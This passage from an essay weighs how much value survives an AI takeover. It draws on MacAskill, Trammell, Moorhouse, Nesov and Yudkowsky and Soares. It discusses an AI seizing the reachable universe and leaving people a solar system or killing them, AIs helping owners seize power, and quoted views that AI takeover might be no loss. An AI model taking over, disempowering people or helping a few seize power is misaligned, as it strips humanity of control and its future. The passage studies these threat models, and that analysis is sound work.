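In this model, MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, along with extinction. In a supplement to the series, he and Trammell define failure more exactly, as a future whose value is within a thousandth of zero. If value is proportional to resources and the AI does nothing worthwhile, people would need to keep about 4 million galaxies, and use them perfectly, to avoid failure. A future in which people kept only one star would count as a failure, just as extinction would. MacAskill and Trammell concede that it can seem strange to count some AI takeovers as failures to survive and not others. They considered sorting futures by whether humans control them, but found that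 boundary too blurry.

Forecasts in this debate depend heavily on the definition of survival. Nesov, for example, guessed that people had a 2 per cent chance of getting a significant part of the reachable universe and about a 77 per cent chance of a comfortable but powerless future. The chance of survival is therefore about 79 per cent if the second outcome counts as survival, and 2 per cent if it doesn't.

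Suppose a "significant part" means a tenth of everything, people make perfect use of whatever they get, and the remaining outcomes are worth nothing. If value is proportional to people's share, the expected value of Nesov's forecast is 0.002, nearly all from the 2 per cent chance that people get a significant part. If value levels off as in the formula above, the expected value is about 0.64, nearly all from the comfortable, powerless futures. So MacAskill's definition is reasonable for someone who thinks value is proportional, but anyone who thinks it levels off should count those futures as survival and as a good outcome.

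In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov treats the small share as a great loss because a civilisation with fewer resources would run out of them sooner. He argues that people who are offered a small share of the universe within ten years could get far more by waiting, perhaps for a thousand years, until they can build superintelligence safely. By Ord's figures, that wait would put about one part in 5 million of the reachable universe out of range. If value is proportional to resources, waiting would be worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of keeping everything by more than about one in 5 million.

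The wait looks much worse to somebody who cares mainly about people alive today, since without better medicine none of them would live to see it end. Nesov acknowledges this argument for hurrying but points out that rushing could also cut those people's lives short.

### Why a comfortable world may fall short

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a world they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Such a world would need few resources. If each person used ten kilowatts, about four times today's average, together they would use less than 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that spared the planet could easily leave room for this.

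MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons besides its small size why this world might be far from the best one. One is that a single flaw could remove most of its value. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety of life, each scored from 0 to 1. A world that scores 0.9 on all five has a value of 0.59. If one score drops to 0.1, the value falls to 0.07. If each score is independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value is only about 0.03.

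The people in such a world might not notice what was wrong. Slavery and the subjugation of women seemed normal to most people in many past societies. A future society might likewise overlook the interests of digital minds that did its work, or ban some experience that would have been among the best things in life.

The best uses of resources may also be far better than ordinary good ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds unlike ours might be capable of much better experiences than any human has had. If so, a galaxy full of pleasant human lives could have only a small fraction of the value that the same matter and energy could produce.

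Multiplying the five scores is open to question. If the value of the future were their average instead, the flawed world would have a value of 0.74. Multiplying is plausible for some combinations, since happiness may be worth little in a world where nobody is free to leave. It is less clear that a world with too little variety has lost nearly all its value.

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a different objection themselves, which is that people can achieve a rare outcome if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. People with superintelligent advisers might likewise work out what a very good future would be and then create it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would agree on the answer or want to act on it, but they are more hopeful about trade. If most people wanted common-sense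 utopia and a minority wanted as many good lives as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy. Both groups would then get nearly everything they wanted.

An AI that spared permanently disempowered people would divide the universe much as a trade would have, even though those people would have no galaxies to trade. People who see little value in having more resources beyond a certain point would get a solar system, and an AI with an open-ended goal would get the rest. For those people, the result would resemble a good bargain, except that they had never agreed to it and couldn't enforce it. People who wanted to fill the galaxies with good lives would lose almost everything they cared about.

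### Could an AI make something good of the rest?

If value is proportional to resources, nearly all of the future's value depends on what the AI does with its own share. Let *q* be the average value of what the AI does with a star, as a fraction of the value of the best possible use of that star. If *q* is one in a billion billion, the AI's part of the universe is worth 400 times as much as a perfect human solar system. If *q* is equally small but negative, because some of the AI's activities cause suffering, the harm is 400 times as large as the good in a perfect human solar system.

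Some prominent people in AI have suggested that a world run by AIs might be no loss. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards. Sutton asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, since humans had themselves succeeded earlier species. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a *New York Times* report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

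An AI's mind might be as capable of joy or friendship as a human one, and an AI civilisation could contain far more such minds than Earth ever will. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a future run by AIs could be nearly perfect if the AIs found the right moral views and acted on them. An AI with other goals might still produce some good. For example, it would need knowledge and great feats of engineering, which some people think are valuable in themselves. But an AI that wanted these only as a means would stop once it had enough for its other goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to someone who buys books to learn from them and ends up with far fewer than a collector.

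Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and want things no human has ever wanted. They think humanity should build superintelligence one day. But they argue that a misaligned AI probably wouldn't create anything of worth. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. They favour a future with room for many kinds of civilisation, but most possible minds would not share this preference. An AI that took everything for its own purpose would leave no room for other civilisations.

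In a parable by Soares, an AI burns humanity for fuel and then fills galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets never say the same thing twice, so the result is very complex. But nobody is watching, because the AI never had feelings and has since taken itself apart to make room for more puppets.

This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence or complexity is enough to make a future good. However, whether AIs could be conscious is an open question, and "nothing of worth" is a hard standard to meet across 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> stars. An AI running that much industry might use some conscious minds as workers, perhaps because they were the easiest kind to build. If their lives were good, a number of them that was tiny by the AI's standards could have more total value than everything in the human solar system. But an indifferent AI would have no reason to make them happy for their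 own sake. So even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nearly all the possible value would be lost, it would be unclear whether the little that remained was good or bad.

Anyone who thinks value levels off also has reason to worry about the AI's share. In the formula above, anything good the AI did could add at most 0.2 to the value of a flourishing human solar system, but suffering could subtract much more. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it more natural to let good and bad things level off separately. If both level off at the same rate, one solar system full of misery, anywhere among those stars, would cancel the 0.8 that people have achieved, and two would make the future worse than extinction.

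A takeover might also deprive aliens of territory. MacAskill guesses that if all life on Earth died out, there would be about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. An expanding AI would probably prevent that. If the aliens would have lived well, an AI that filled the galaxies with puppets could leave the universe worse off than a disaster that wiped out life on Earth.

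### If the AI declines to take over

If an AI that could take over chose not to, people would still have a chance at the whole reachable universe. If value is proportional to resources, that chance is worth a great deal even if people use those resources poorly. A future with MacAskill's 10 per cent of the best possible value would be 40 billion billion times better than a perfect solar system in a universe otherwise empty of value. But the AI's restraint would not determine who got the galaxies or what they did with them.

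Somebody else could very quickly send probes to claim these galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a finished Dyson swarm could power the launch of 40 probes to each of the 4.13 billion galaxies in under two and a half hours. Someone who controlled 1 per cent of the swarm could do it in less than ten days. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could copy itself on arrival and settle the rest of the galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that solar systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever sent the first and fastest probes could keep nearly everything permanently.

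That might be a second AI without the first one's scruples, or it might be a company, a government or a few people with obedient AIs. An AI that never sought power for itself could still help its owners seize it. MacAskill therefore wants advanced AIs to have good values of their own as well as a willingness to accept correction. But to protect everyone else's share by stopping every rival, the first AI might need the kind of power it had declined to take.

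A small group would be less likely than a large one to use the universe well. Suppose one person in a hundred would put a galaxy to a really good use. If ten people chosen at random controlled everything, there would be a 90 per cent chance that none of them would do so. With a thousand people, that chance would be about one in 23,000, and the others could trade with those who had better plans. People who seized power would also differ from a random sample, because they would be unusually willing to take what others had a claim to.

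Sharing the galaxies equally would avoid that problem, but people might still waste them. Each of the 8 billion people alive would get half a galaxy, which some might leave empty and others might fill with monuments to themselves. Great wealth doesn't reliably make people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires give away about 50 billion dollars a year, or 6 per cent of what their fortunes could be expected to earn. People could ask a superintelligent AI for moral advice, but they might choose an adviser that already shared their opinions.

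Some owners might use their resources for extortion, threatening to create suffering unless a more compassionate neighbour handed over some stars. If suffering counted for a hundred times as much as the same amount of happiness, using 1 per cent of all resources to carry out such threats would make the future bad overall. A universe controlled by humans could then be worse than one in which the AI left people a single star and did nothing harmful with the rest.

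It might also be a bad sign if people kept control only because an AI had let them. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 per cent of the best possible one, while a badly run world has a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. At first, if people survive, the expected value of the future is 10 per cent. If people then learn that only a last-minute rescue prevented a catastrophe, the chance that their world is badly run rises to 95 per cent, and the expected value falls to 1.9 per cent.

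An AI's unexpected mercy would be a rescue of this kind, because people would have built something able to overthrow them without knowing what it would do. If the AI instead held back because its developers knew how to give it good values, its restraint would be evidence that the world was better run.
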